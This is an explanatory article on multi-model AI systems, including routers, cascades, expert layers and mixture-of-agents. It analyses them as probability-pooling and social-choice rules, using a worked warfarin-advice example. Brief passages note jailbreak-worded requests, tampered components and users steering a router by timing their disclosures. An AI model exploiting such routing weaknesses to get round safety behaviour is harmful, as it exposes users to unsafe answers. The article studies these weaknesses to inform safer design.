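# Choosing or blending: routers, mixture-of-experts and mixture-of-agents as collective decision rules

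## Systems built from several models and how they answer a request

A multi-model system is an AI system in which more than one trained model, or more than one part of a single model, can shape the answer to a request. A chatbot that looks like one model may pass each question to one of a dozen models, or collect drafts from several and merge them. Some of the largest language models also contain hundreds of small sub-networks in every layer and run only a few of them for each word. Engineers usually compare these designs by cost and accuracy. The designs are also rules for turning several opinions into one, which are studied in the theory of opinion pooling, for combining people's probabilities, and in social choice theory, for combining their votes or preferences.

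### Probabilities, components and gates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, often by a weighted lottery, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until the answer is complete. The answer as a whole therefore has a probability too. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, obtain it by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. For a request x and an answer y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

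p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This number is tiny for an answer of ordinary length. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the whole answer would have about one chance in 38,000. So for a given request, a model defines a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible answers, and two models differ in how they spread probability over those answers.

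Some of those answers do harm. Take a user who writes: "I'm on warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, ibuprofen on top of it raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a plain "yes, go ahead" could put the user in hospital. No single wording of that bad advice is likely, but there are a great many wordings. A model's harm probability on this request is the sum of the probabilities of all of them:

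p(U | x) = the sum of p(y | x) over every answer y in U,

where U is the set of harmful answers. Kalai and colleagues call this quantity "risk", and their definition does not require anyone to be able to list U. That matters because inspection cannot always pick out the harmful outputs; a long program may hide a security hole that no reviewer would find. The measure is a narrow one all the same. It applies to one request at a time and, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out harm that arises from several interactions together.

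A component is a model or sub-network that could produce the system's answer or contribute to it. A gate is a function that gives each component a weight for a given input. The weights are normally zero or more and add up to one. Top-one gating gives all the weight to a single component for each input. A router is a top-one gate that sends each whole request to one of several complete models.

The reachable set consists of the components that a user can get an answer from by sending some request. It can be smaller than the list of installed models, and an operator can shrink it on purpose. One version of Microsoft's commercial *Model Router* offers 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI behind a single address. Microsoft's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026) put the number at 28 by May 2026. Customers can restrict the router to a subset of the models. Microsoft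 recommends this for compliance, since new models then stay out until the customer adds them, but it also advises keeping at least two models in the subset so that one can take over if the other fails.

### One question, five designs

Suppose that three models, A, B and C, are available to answer the warfarin question.

One kind of ensemble runs all three models and averages their next-token probabilities. If A gives "No" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, B 0.6 and C 0.1, the average is 0.5. The system picks a token from the averaged distribution, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back to all three models. If the token is "No", C then continues an answer that it would probably have begun differently.

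This kind of averaging requires a shared vocabulary, which models from different developers rarely have. One model may represent "ibuprofen" as a single token while another splits it into three. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the solutions. Some methods merge the vocabularies into one large dictionary, others translate each model's distribution into a common space, and one uses only each model's most probable tokens. The problem gets worse as answers get longer. *When to Ensemble* (2025) reports that mismatched tokens make long stretches of reasoning unstable, and it proposes averaging only at selected points.

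A router runs only one of the three models. Microsoft's router is itself a trained model, much smaller than the ones it chooses among. It analyses the prompt and the conversation so far, estimates which model in the pool would give the best result, and forwards the request to that model. *RouterEval* (2025), a benchmark for routers, distinguishes a router, which assigns the input before any candidate has run, from an ensemble, in which every candidate processes the input.

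The choice therefore rests on predictions. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, write it as picking the model with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × predicted quality − λ × predicted cost,

where λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the user cares about cost. Their router makes this choice afresh at every turn of a conversation, so B may answer the warfarin question and A the follow-up. A good choice then depends on what the gate takes as input. If the user goes on to ask "and paracetamol?", a router that works from the last message alone has no way of telling that a blood thinner is involved. Xue and colleagues give a similar case, in which "what should I eat?" follows a discussion of COVID symptoms. Pictures raise the same difficulty on Microsoft's service, where, Microsoft notes, they have no influence on the routing decision. A photograph of the user's pill packet would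 reach the chosen model without having affected which model that was.

In a cascade, the choice comes after the first model has answered. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe systems that try a small, fast model first and move to a larger one only if the first answer seems inadequate. In the warfarin example, A would write a complete reply, and the system would then compute a confidence score, perhaps from the probabilities A assigned to its own tokens or from a separate checking model. If the score is above a threshold, the user gets A's reply. Otherwise the system defers, passing the question to B and, if necessary, to C. A deferred question therefore uses the compute of every model tried. A cascade fails when the first model is wrong but confident, because its answer goes straight to the user. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues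 (2026) reviewed 2,289 studies in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* and recorded miscalibration (confidence that does not match accuracy) as a failure in 75% of the work on choosing among whole models.

With sparse expert layers, the choice happens inside a single model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden vector, which each layer transforms in turn. In a sparse expert layer, a gate scores many small sub-networks, called experts, runs only the few with the highest scores, and outputs a weighted sum of their results. The larger model in DeepSeek's V4 series (2026) has 61 such layers. Each has 384 experts, of which six run for each token, and one shared expert that always runs. If "warfarin" were one token, it would pass through 366 of the more than 23,000 selectable experts, plus the 61 shared ones. The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters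 per token, about 3%.

Each of these experts turns one vector into another, and only the last stage of the model converts the result into probabilities for the next word, so no expert produces its own probabilities, let alone an answer to the medical question. The gate doesn't always use the context. In the first three layers, DeepSeek replaced the learned choice of experts with a fixed formula that depends only on the token's identity, so "warfarin" would go to the same experts in those layers whether it appeared in a medical question or a crossword clue.

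A mixture-of-agents combines finished text from several models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. Models called proposers each write an answer, and the system pastes these answers into a prompt for another model, with instructions to write a single, better answer and a warning that some of the drafts may be biased or wrong. This can repeat for several rounds before a final model, the aggregator, writes the reply the user sees. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) study a version they label 3-3-1, in which three proposers answer the question, three more models each write a new answer using those drafts, and one aggregator writes the final reply, for a total of seven model runs per question.

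| Design | What the system combines | When it chooses | How often | How many components run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging ensemble | Next-token probabilities | It makes no choice among components | Every token | All |
| Router | Nothing; one model's answer stands | Before any model answers | Every request or turn | One, plus the gate |
| Cascade | Nothing; the last model tried answers | After each attempt | Once per attempt | From one to all |
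| Sparse expert layers | Hidden vectors | Before the chosen experts run | Every token, in every such layer | A few per layer |
| Mixture-of-agents | Written text | After the proposers answer | Once per round | All |

Real systems mix these designs. Some methods in the survey by Chen and colleagues choose one whole model for each token, so they select as a router does but as often as an ensemble combines outputs. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) describes a health-advice system that classifies the user's request, looks up the matching agents in a fixed table, runs them in parallel and has a final model combine their outputs. The first two steps are routing, and the rest is close to a mixture-of-agents. In the Model Council feature of Microsoft's Copilot, GPT and Claude models each write a full report on the same question, and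 a summary sets out where they agree and differ. The user then chooses between the reports rather than receiving a merged answer.

### Fixed weights and weights that depend on the input

A plain average of A, B and C gives each a weight of one third, whatever the question. The designer could give A half the weight because it did best in testing, but the weights would still be fixed before anyone asked a question. A gate, in the sense of interest here, changes the weights with the input. The change can be gradual. One ensemble method that Chen and colleagues describe reweights the models at every step according to how well each predicts the text so far, on the assumption that a model is better suited to text it predicts well. A router makes the most abrupt change possible, giving all the weight to one model and none to the others.

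Two of the five designs fit this scheme only loosely. In a cascade, the weights depend on both the request and the first model's reply, which determines whether A keeps the question. A mixture-of-agents has no explicit weights. Wang and colleagues remark that a language model takes over the roles of both the gate and the experts. An observer therefore has to infer each proposer's influence by comparing the drafts with the final text.

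### Why developers build them

Developers usually use a router or cascade to reduce cost. Most questions do not need the most expensive model, so these systems keep it for the ones that do. Xue and colleagues report that their router matched the strongest model's quality at a cost up to 20.3% lower than the best competing router needed. Routing often saves time too, because small models respond faster. However, Microsoft bills for the router's input on top of the chosen model's fee, and advises developers in its guide to check whether the routing step cancels out the time saved.

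The other common reason is that models are good at different things. Wang and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4-based judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Their system won 47.8% of the comparisons when it worked from one draft, 56.7% with six drafts from the same model, and 61.3% with six drafts from different models. On these 2024 models, about two thirds of the gain therefore came from having more drafts, and the rest from using different models. Specialised skills can also be combined in a single model before it answers any requests. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained one model to imitate them all.

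Systems meant to cut costs tend to choose rather than blend. A review by Mai and colleagues found selection in 70% of the studies on expert layers, 83% of those on choosing among models and 91% of those on assigning tasks to agents. Among studies that reported on quality, blending improved it in 86% of cases and selection in 68%. Among those that reported on computing cost, blending reduced it in 43% and selection in 53%. Each study picked its own baseline, so these figures are better evidence of what researchers claim than of what a buyer would get. The review also left out ensembles that run every model, which makes selection look somewhat more dominant than it is.

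For the person asking about warfarin, the bill matters less than who decides the answer and which component determines how safe the system is. When a router sends the question to B, B alone decides the answer, even if A and C would both have disagreed. In social choice terms, this resembles a dictatorship in which the dictator changes with the question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate safety scores for the fast model and the reasoning model behind that system's router. On requests about non-violent crime worded to get round a model's refusals, the reasoning model's output was safe in 99.5% of cases and the fast model's in 93.4%, so the fast model was about thirteen times as likely to produce unsafe output. Whether the whole system is as unsafe as the worst component a user can reach, or closer to the average, depends on how the router responds to the user's wording.

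## Averaging, multiplying or picking one distribution

The two standard ways to merge several models' probability distributions are to average the probabilities or multiply them. The results differ most when one model is far more dangerous than the rest. Suppose models A and B each give a harmful answer to the warfarin question with probability 0.001, and C gives one with probability 0.9. With equal weights, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.301 under averaging and about 0.020 under multiplying. If a router sends the question to C, the probability is 0.9.

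### The two pools

Write p₁(y) to pₙ(y) for the probabilities that n models assign to an answer y, and w₁ to wₙ for their weights, which are zero or more and add up to one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average:

P(y) = w₁ p₁(y) + w₂ p₂(y) + … + wₙ pₙ(y).

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace this rule to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. The logarithmic pool, which many authors call the geometric pool, is a weighted geometric average that has to be rescaled:

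P(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × … × pₙ(y)^wₙ ÷ Z.

Z is the sum of the product over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the pooled probabilities add up to one. The linear pool needs no rescaling, because an average of distributions already adds up to one.

In the example, "harmful" and "harmless" are the only two outcomes, and each model has a weight of one third. The linear pool gives a harm probability of (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.301. For the logarithmic pool, the cube root of the product of the harm probabilities, 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.9, is 0.00965, and the cube root of the product of the harmless probabilities, 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.1, is 0.464. Dividing 0.00965 by the sum of the two roots, Z = 0.4735, gives a harm probability of 0.020. The gap between the pools widens as A and B get safer. If their harm probabilities fell to one in a million, the logarithmic pool would drop to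 about 0.0002, while the linear pool would stay at about 0.3, because C alone contributes 0.9 ÷ 3 to the average.

Moving weight towards C brings the two pools together:

| Weight on C (A and B share the rest equally) | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.301 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.593 |
| 0.98 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The last row is top-one gating. With a weight of 1 on C and 0 on the others, both the linear and logarithmic formulas reduce to C's distribution, the latter because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. Picking a component is therefore the limiting case of both pools, with one complication for the logarithmic pool when a probability is exactly zero. If A assigns zero to an answer, the logarithmic pool also assigns it zero as long as A has any weight, and the answer can become possible again only when A's weight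 reaches zero. A language model's raw output contains no exact zeros, but common sampling settings create them by cutting off all but the most likely tokens.

### Two kinds of compromise

Each pool is also the answer to an optimisation problem: find the single distribution that lies closest, on average, to those of the members. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum over y of P(y) × log(P(y) ÷ Q(y)).

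The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum. It is large when Q gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under P, and much smaller when Q gives too much probability to an answer that is rare under P. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive the linear pool from one direction of the divergence and the logarithmic pool from the other.

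Put the members first, and look for the P that minimises

w₁ KL(p₁ ‖ P) + … + wₙ KL(pₙ ‖ P).

Each logarithm splits into log pᵢ(y) minus log P(y). The log pᵢ(y) terms do not involve P, so they do not affect the choice. The remaining terms add up to minus the sum over y of M(y) × log P(y), where M is the linear pool. This equals KL(M ‖ P) plus a constant, and KL(M ‖ P) reaches its minimum of zero when P = M, so the linear pool is the best compromise.

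Now put the compromise first, and minimise

w₁ KL(P ‖ p₁) + … + wₙ KL(P ‖ pₙ).

The terms in log P(y) combine, since the weights add up to one, and the terms in log pᵢ(y) combine into the logarithm of the weighted product. That product is Z × Q(y), where Q is the logarithmic pool. The whole expression is then KL(P ‖ Q) − log Z. Z does not depend on P, so the minimum lies at P = Q. (Symbols are safer than names here. Lee and colleagues call this direction "forward", whereas much of machine learning calls it "reverse".)

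The two directions explain the two results for the warfarin question. The linear pool has to assign some probability to every answer that any member rates as likely, and C gives harmful answers a very high probability. Both A and B give those answers a very low probability, so the logarithmic pool, which has to assign little probability to any answer that even one member rates as very unlikely, does the same.

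The leftover term, −log Z, measures how much the logarithmic pool improves on the models' average log loss. Log loss, a common score for forecasts, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the example, −log Z is 0.75 with natural logarithms, and the pool's loss is lower than the three models' average by exactly that amount, whether the answer turns out to be harmful or harmless. According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022), the rule's defining merit is that, under log loss, no other pool guarantees a larger improvement over trusting an expert chosen at random.

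### Mixtures of experts and products of experts

In machine learning, a linear pool whose weights depend on the input is called a mixture of experts. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 1991, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Several small networks, the experts, receive the same input x, and a gating network turns x into weights w₁(x) to wₙ(x). Each expert was meant to specialise in some of the inputs. Whether they do depends on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

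Let d be the correct output and oᵢ the output of expert i. An obvious loss is the squared distance between d and the weighted blend of all the outputs. Under this loss each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, so a change in one expert changes the task of all the rest, and many experts end up contributing to every case. Jacobs and colleagues compared each expert with d separately. The simplest way to do so is to weight the separate errors,

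w₁(x) ‖d − o₁‖² + … + wₙ(x) ‖d − oₙ‖²,

which is the expected error of a system that picks one expert by lot, with the gate's weights as the odds. The loss they preferred treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and takes the log loss of the linear pool of those distributions:

−log [ w₁(x) exp(−½‖d − o₁‖²) + … + wₙ(x) exp(−½‖d − oₙ‖²) ].

This formula makes the experts compete. Training corrects expert i in proportion to its distance from d multiplied by its share of the sum in the brackets. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and one is at distance 1 from the correct output and the other at distance 2. Their shares are 0.82 and 0.18, so their corrections are 0.82 and 0.36, and the better expert learns more from the example. With the simple weighted errors, the corrections would have been 1 and 2, and the worse expert would have learned more.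 Training also moves the gate's weights towards the shares, so the better expert starts with more than half the weight on the next similar input. Its small early advantage grows with further training, and it comes to specialise in inputs of that kind.

The match with linear pooling holds because these experts, unlike those in a language model's sparse expert layers, define distributions over the final output.

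Hinton later proposed the product of experts, which multiplies the experts' distributions and rescales the result. Lee and colleagues class it as a logarithmic pool, together with any ensemble that combines logits. Logits are the raw scores that a network's last layer gives to the possible outputs, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Multiplying probabilities therefore corresponds to adding logits, and raising a probability to the power wᵢ to multiplying its logit by wᵢ. An ensemble that averages its models' logits and then applies softmax computes the logarithmic pool exactly.

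A plain product differs only in giving every expert an exponent of 1, so the exponents add up to n instead of 1. Dietrich and List treat this as a separate rule, multiplicative pooling, and argue that it suits members who hold different private information. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen that shows why. A doctor is 97% confident about a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. Christensen's intuition is that the doctor should become more confident. The linear and logarithmic pools both give about 96.5%, below the doctor's initial 97%, while the plain product gives 99.9%.

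The product is too extreme if the two doctors have read the same chart and the same textbook, because it counts the shared evidence twice. Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool for members with the same information. Language models from different developers learn from heavily overlapping text, so they are closer to doctors who have read the same chart. A plain product of A, B and C would put the probability of harmful advice at about 0.000009, which is justified only if A and B have independent reasons to think the combination is dangerous.

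### How one member can suppress a good answer

Multiplication suppresses good answers as readily as bad ones. Suppose A and B both give the correct warning about bleeding with probability 0.9, and C gives it with probability 0.000001. The linear pool gives the warning with probability 0.6, and the logarithmic pool with 0.041. If C's figure were one in a billion, the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.004 and the linear pool would stay at 0.6. Lee and colleagues call the extreme form the veto effect, in which a zero from any member with positive weight removes an answer from the pool.

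A low weight limits C's influence in the linear pool, where a member of weight 0.1 can change the probability of an answer by at most 0.1. It gives much less protection in the logarithmic pool. There, a member of weight 0.1 can cut an answer's pooled odds a thousandfold by cutting its own odds for that answer by a factor of 10³⁰. This takes a change of only about 69 in a logit, which nothing in a network's last layer prevents.

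The value of this sensitivity depends on how reliable the extreme figures are. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in which one expert assigns an outcome 0.1% and another 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 3% and the linear pool about 25%. If the experts are calibrated, meaning that outcomes they assign 0.1% happen one time in a thousand, the first expert must have strong evidence and the second has none, so 3% is the more sensible figure.

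Without calibration, the same property defeats any attempt to learn good weights. Neyman and Roughgarden consider an algorithm that sets the weights round by round, where the goal is to do nearly as well as the best fixed weights in hindsight. An adversary who controls both the forecasts and the outcomes can defeat it in the first round by having the expert with the larger weight assign a minute probability to some outcome, then making that outcome happen. The resulting loss is too large to make up in later rounds. If the experts have to be calibrated, they prove that an algorithm can succeed. Its expected shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than √T × log T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. They point to evidence that large networks are often calibrated. This gives some reassurance about honest mistakes, but a component that somebody has tampered with can output whatever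 probabilities the attacker wants.

### The axioms behind each rule

Theorists of opinion pooling usually compare rules by listing axioms, which are properties a good rule should have, and proving which rules satisfy them. Three axioms single out the linear pool or nearly do.

Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "the answer is harmful". Zero preservation requires the pool to give an event zero probability if every member does. Unanimity preservation requires the pool to reproduce the members' distribution when they all agree on it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana report in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* that work from the early 1980s established that, with at least three disjoint events, the linear pools are the only rules with both eventwise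 independence and zero preservation. The same result holds if unanimity preservation replaces zero preservation.

The proof is short enough to sketch. Divide the possible answers into three groups, and let the lists x, y and 1 − x − y hold the members' probabilities for the groups. By eventwise independence, a separate function converts each list into a pooled probability, and the three results must add up to one. Set y to zero for every member. By zero preservation the second group drops out, and the functions for the first and third groups alone must add up to one. Setting x to zero in the same way shows that the first and second groups obey the same equation, so they share one function, D, and by symmetry the third shares it as well. Merging the first two groups into one then gives

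D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).

Weighted sums are the only functions with this property whose values stay between 0 and 1. The weights add up to one because an event that is certain to happen must have a pooled probability of one.

The argument requires a third group, because with just two outcomes, "harmful" and "harmless", the logarithmic pool also depends only on the members' harm probabilities and so passes the test. With more outcomes it fails, because Z depends on the probabilities of all the other answers. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50%. If they disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light, and the pool covers all three outcomes, the pooled chance of no rain rises slightly above 50%.

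The same effect can change the 0.020 in the warfarin example. Suppose there are two safe replies, "no" and "ask your pharmacist". A gives "no" a probability of 0.989 and "ask" 0.010, B reverses these two figures, and C gives each 0.05. The harm probabilities are still 0.001, 0.001 and 0.9. The linear pool remains at 0.301, but the logarithmic pool rises from 0.020 to 0.058, because each safe reply now has a low probability under either A or B, which reduces its pooled probability.

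The cancelling can make the pool more likely to give a harmful reply than any of its members. Suppose two models each give the same harmful reply with probability 0.1, while one puts 0.89 on "no" and 0.01 on "ask" and the other does the reverse. Their logarithmic pool gives the harmful reply with probability 0.35. Neyman and Roughgarden present the same arithmetic as an advantage. In their example, two experts have each found strong evidence against a different outcome, and the pool puts 94.6% of the probability on the third outcome, to which each expert had given about half. This is good reasoning for forecasts of a single fact. But when models write answers, two of them may express the same safe advice in different words, so a low probability for a particular wording is no evidence that the advice is wrong.

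The axiom in favour of the logarithmic pool is external Bayesianity, which requires the same result whether the members update on a shared piece of evidence before pooling or the pool is updated on it afterwards. To update on evidence, a member multiplies its probability for each outcome by L, the chance of seeing that evidence if the outcome is true, and rescales. Dietrich and List prove in one line that the logarithmic pool satisfies the axiom. If every member multiplies by L first, the pool contains the factor L^w₁ × … × L^wₙ, which equals L because the weights add up to one. Updating the pool afterwards gives the same factor. For a plain product the factor is Lⁿ, so the evidence counts n times, unless it only rules out some outcomes, in which case L is 0 or 1 and Lⁿ equals L.

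With linear pooling, the result can depend on whether the members update on the evidence before or after pooling. According to a 1964 theorem by Albert Madansky, which Elkin and Pettigrew state for two members, the order makes no difference only if one member has all the weight, the members agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on the conclusion once they have the evidence.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, then described all externally Bayesian rules. Dietrich and List point out that these include variants whose weights depend on the members' opinions, and they regard the extra conditions that exclude these variants as technical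 and not compelling in themselves.

In another 1984 paper, Genest showed that the only rule satisfying two appealing axioms of group rationality is one that ignores all opinions but one. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that the results already stated imply the same conclusion. Eventwise independence and unanimity preservation require the pool to be linear, and a linear pool is externally Bayesian for all possible opinions only if one member has all the weight.

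| Axiom | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | One fixed component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventwise independence | Yes | Only with two outcomes | Yes |
| Zero preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | Yes |

The only rule that passes every test is to pick one component and always use it. In the theory of opinion pooling this is called a dictatorship, and most writers add an axiom to rule it out. An engineer has less reason to object, since there is no obligation to give every model a say. Elkin and Pettigrew accept a dictator in some cases, such as when the head of an intelligence agency has seen every report that the junior officers have seen, and others too.

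Blending is possible only because the components supply probabilities. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, compare pooling probabilities with pooling yes-or-no judgments. When the questions have enough logical connections between them, independence and the preservation of consensus lead to a weighted average for probabilities but a dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments.

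### Pooling whole answers and pooling tokens

External Bayesianity matters for language models because a model in effect updates on new information with every token it adds. An ensemble can therefore pool either the distributions over whole answers or, as real averaging ensembles do, the next-token distributions at each step. The axioms show that these two methods give different results.

In the earlier case, A, B and C give "No" a probability of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 as the first token. If they then recommend calling the doctor with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, an ensemble that averages again with equal weights gives the recommendation a probability of 0.70. In a linear pool of whole answers, the probability after "No" is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) ÷ 1.5, or 0.86. C produces few of the answers that start with "No", so it should have little influence on how they continue.

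A 1968 theorem by Howard Raiffa, which Elkin and Pettigrew set out, gives the weights that make the two levels agree. Each member's new weight must be proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the evidence. After "No", the weights of A, B and C move from a third each to 0.53, 0.40 and 0.07. The ensemble method mentioned by Chen and colleagues works similarly, favouring models that predicted the text so far. In the 1991 mixture of experts, the same formula gives the shares that determine how much each expert learns, with the correct output as the evidence.

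Elkin and Pettigrew use Raiffa's theorem to defend the linear pool. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and then the newspaper reports that it did. The one who expected the win now has the better record and deserves more weight, so it looks wrong to keep the weights fixed, as external Bayesianity requires of the logarithmic pool. Dietrich and List answer that anyone who can choose when to release information can manipulate a rule that violates external Bayesianity. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, add that a bookmaker could exploit a group using such a rule with a series of bets that is certain to lose it money.

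Averaging logits token by token also differs from pooling whole answers. In a logarithmic pool of whole answers, the weights stay the same after conditioning on the text so far. But the probability of the next token is a sum over all the ways the answer could continue, and that sum depends on how much the models' continuations overlap. Averaging next-token logits ignores this overlap. Results about distributions over whole answers therefore do not automatically hold for token-by-token ensembles under either pool.

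### Weights that change with the input

The axioms assume fixed weights, whereas a gate sets new weights for each request. Within a single request, however, the weights are fixed and are the same for every possible answer. A gated linear pool therefore keeps eventwise independence, zero preservation and unanimity preservation for that request, and its harm probability always lies between those of the safest and the most dangerous component. Even a bad gate cannot make a linear pool produce an answer that none of its components would give. A gated logarithmic pool keeps zero and unanimity preservation, but its harm probability can exceed that of its most dangerous component, as the example with two harmful probabilities of 0.1 shows.

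It matters that the weights are the same for every answer. Dietrich and List point out that weights that vary with the event can break the basic rules of probability, even if they seem a natural way to respect expertise. For example, trusting A about whether advice is harmful and C about whether it is harmless would give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, which do not add up to one.

Some gates look at the components' outputs as well as the request, for example to favour the most confident model. If all the components give the same distribution, the pool still returns it, and an answer they all give zero probability still gets zero. Eventwise independence fails, because a change in A's probability for one answer can alter A's weight for all of them. Most of the difference between linear and logarithmic pools also disappears. Neyman and Roughgarden take two experts who give an outcome 90% and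 50%. A designer who has seen these figures can make a logarithmic pool return exactly 70%, the linear average, by giving the first expert a weight of about 0.39. Readers can therefore infer very little about how such a system behaves from the name of its formula, and need to examine the properties of the gate.

External Bayesianity is the easiest of the axioms to break. Dietrich and List note that a logarithmic pool with variable weights can keep it only if the weights stay the same across all the sets of opinions that the members could reach from one another by learning shared information. A gate that reads each new message will usually break this condition. Even top-one gating then loses the axiom, although a single fixed component satisfies it. Suppose a user asks about ibuprofen and the router picks A, then the user mentions warfarin and the router picks B. The reply is B's view of all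 the facts, not A's view updated on the warfarin. *MultiTurnRoute* works this way because it chooses again at every turn. A router that chooses only once, at the first message, avoids the problem for the rest of the conversation, but a user who puts all the facts in that message may get a different model from one who reveals them gradually. Users can therefore influence which component answers by deciding what to disclose and when, which is the manipulation that Dietrich and List describe.

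Eventwise independence also fails once the event covers more than one request. Suppose half of all requests are medical and half are about programming. A gives harmful answers to 2% of medical requests and no programming requests, and B does the reverse, so each has an overall harm rate of 1%. A fixed equal-weight average of the two also has a rate of 1%. A router that sends medical requests to A and programming requests to B has a rate of 2%, while one that does the opposite has a rate of zero.

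## When choosing one component per input is a dictatorship

A router that sends medical questions to model A and programming questions to model B lets A alone determine the medical answers but gives it no influence on the others. Whether this makes A a dictator depends on the economist Kenneth Arrow's definition, which he wrote for voters and which must be adapted to apply to models.

### Arrow's dictator

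Arrow asked how to derive one ranking of some alternatives from the rankings of several people. The method has to work before anyone knows what the people prefer, so it must produce a result for every combination of rankings they might turn out to have. Arrow called such a combination a profile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the condition of non-dictatorship rules out methods under which the group's ranking must always agree with one individual's strict preferences. Written out, person i is a dictator if

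for every profile and every pair of alternatives x and y, whenever i strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.

The most important words in the definition are "for every profile". Suppose three people decide each pair of alternatives by majority vote, and the result matches the first voter's ranking. That voter is still not a dictator, because the group's ranking would have been different if the other two had both disagreed with that voter on any pair. The definition also doesn't cover pairs between which the dictator is indifferent, so other people may decide those.

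Arrow's theorem shows that, with at least three alternatives, only a dictatorship can accept every combination of individual rankings, always produce a ranking without cycles, follow any strict preference that everyone shares, and rank each pair of alternatives solely by people's preferences between those two.

### A dictator for each input

Arrow's framework assumes a fixed set of people and alternatives. In a multi-model system, the components stay the same, but each request brings a new set of possible answers. Elections for the same office have a similar problem, because the candidates change while the voting method stays the same. The simplest solution is to apply Arrow's framework to each request separately and ask whether that request has a dictator.

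Write F(x; p₁, …, pₙ) for the system's output on input x when the components' outputs are p₁ to pₙ. The system is a context-dependent dictatorship if there is a function g, which assigns a component to each input, such that

F(x; p₁, …, pₙ) = the output of component g(x), for every input x and every profile p₁, …, pₙ.

This definition builds on Arrow's, and social choice theory has no established term for it. For a single input, it matches what Dietrich and List call an expert rule in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2017), which is a linear pool where one member has a weight of 1. If g picks the same component for every input, the system is a dictatorship in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, each input has a dictator, but no component is the dictator for every input.

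Arrow's theorem applies to each request separately. Suppose there were at least three candidate answers, the components could only rank them, and the system met all of Arrow's other requirements on every request. Then every request would have a dictator. Systems that blend avoid this because their components supply more than rankings.

In the definition, g may depend on the input but not on the outputs. Without that restriction, a system would count as a dictatorship if its output always matched some component's output, which is true of almost any selection rule, including some that consult every component. Suppose A, B and C estimate the probability that a reply is harmful at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.9, and the system adopts the median, 0.002. The median of three numbers is always one of the three, but no component is a dictator here. Even B, whose estimate was adopted, could not have moved the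 result below 0.001 or above 0.9. The result of a majority vote between yes and no also always matches some voter's answer, and a judge model that reads every draft and returns the best one unchanged always matches some component's draft.

The definition also takes the gate g as given. Developers often train routers on records of how well each component has answered, so the components' earlier outputs help shape g. If A gets worse at medicine and the operator retrains the router, medical questions may start going to B. Until then, the system keeps returning A's answers to those questions, however bad they are.

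### Lotteries, vetoes and fixed orders

A random dictatorship draws one component at random and adopts its output. That component has as much control as one picked by a router, but the input does not determine which component is drawn. Lee and colleagues interpret the linear pool as a random dictatorship. If component i is drawn with probability wᵢ, the overall chance of each answer equals its probability in the linear pool. In the warfarin example, nearly all of the pool's probability of harm comes from the chance that C is drawn.

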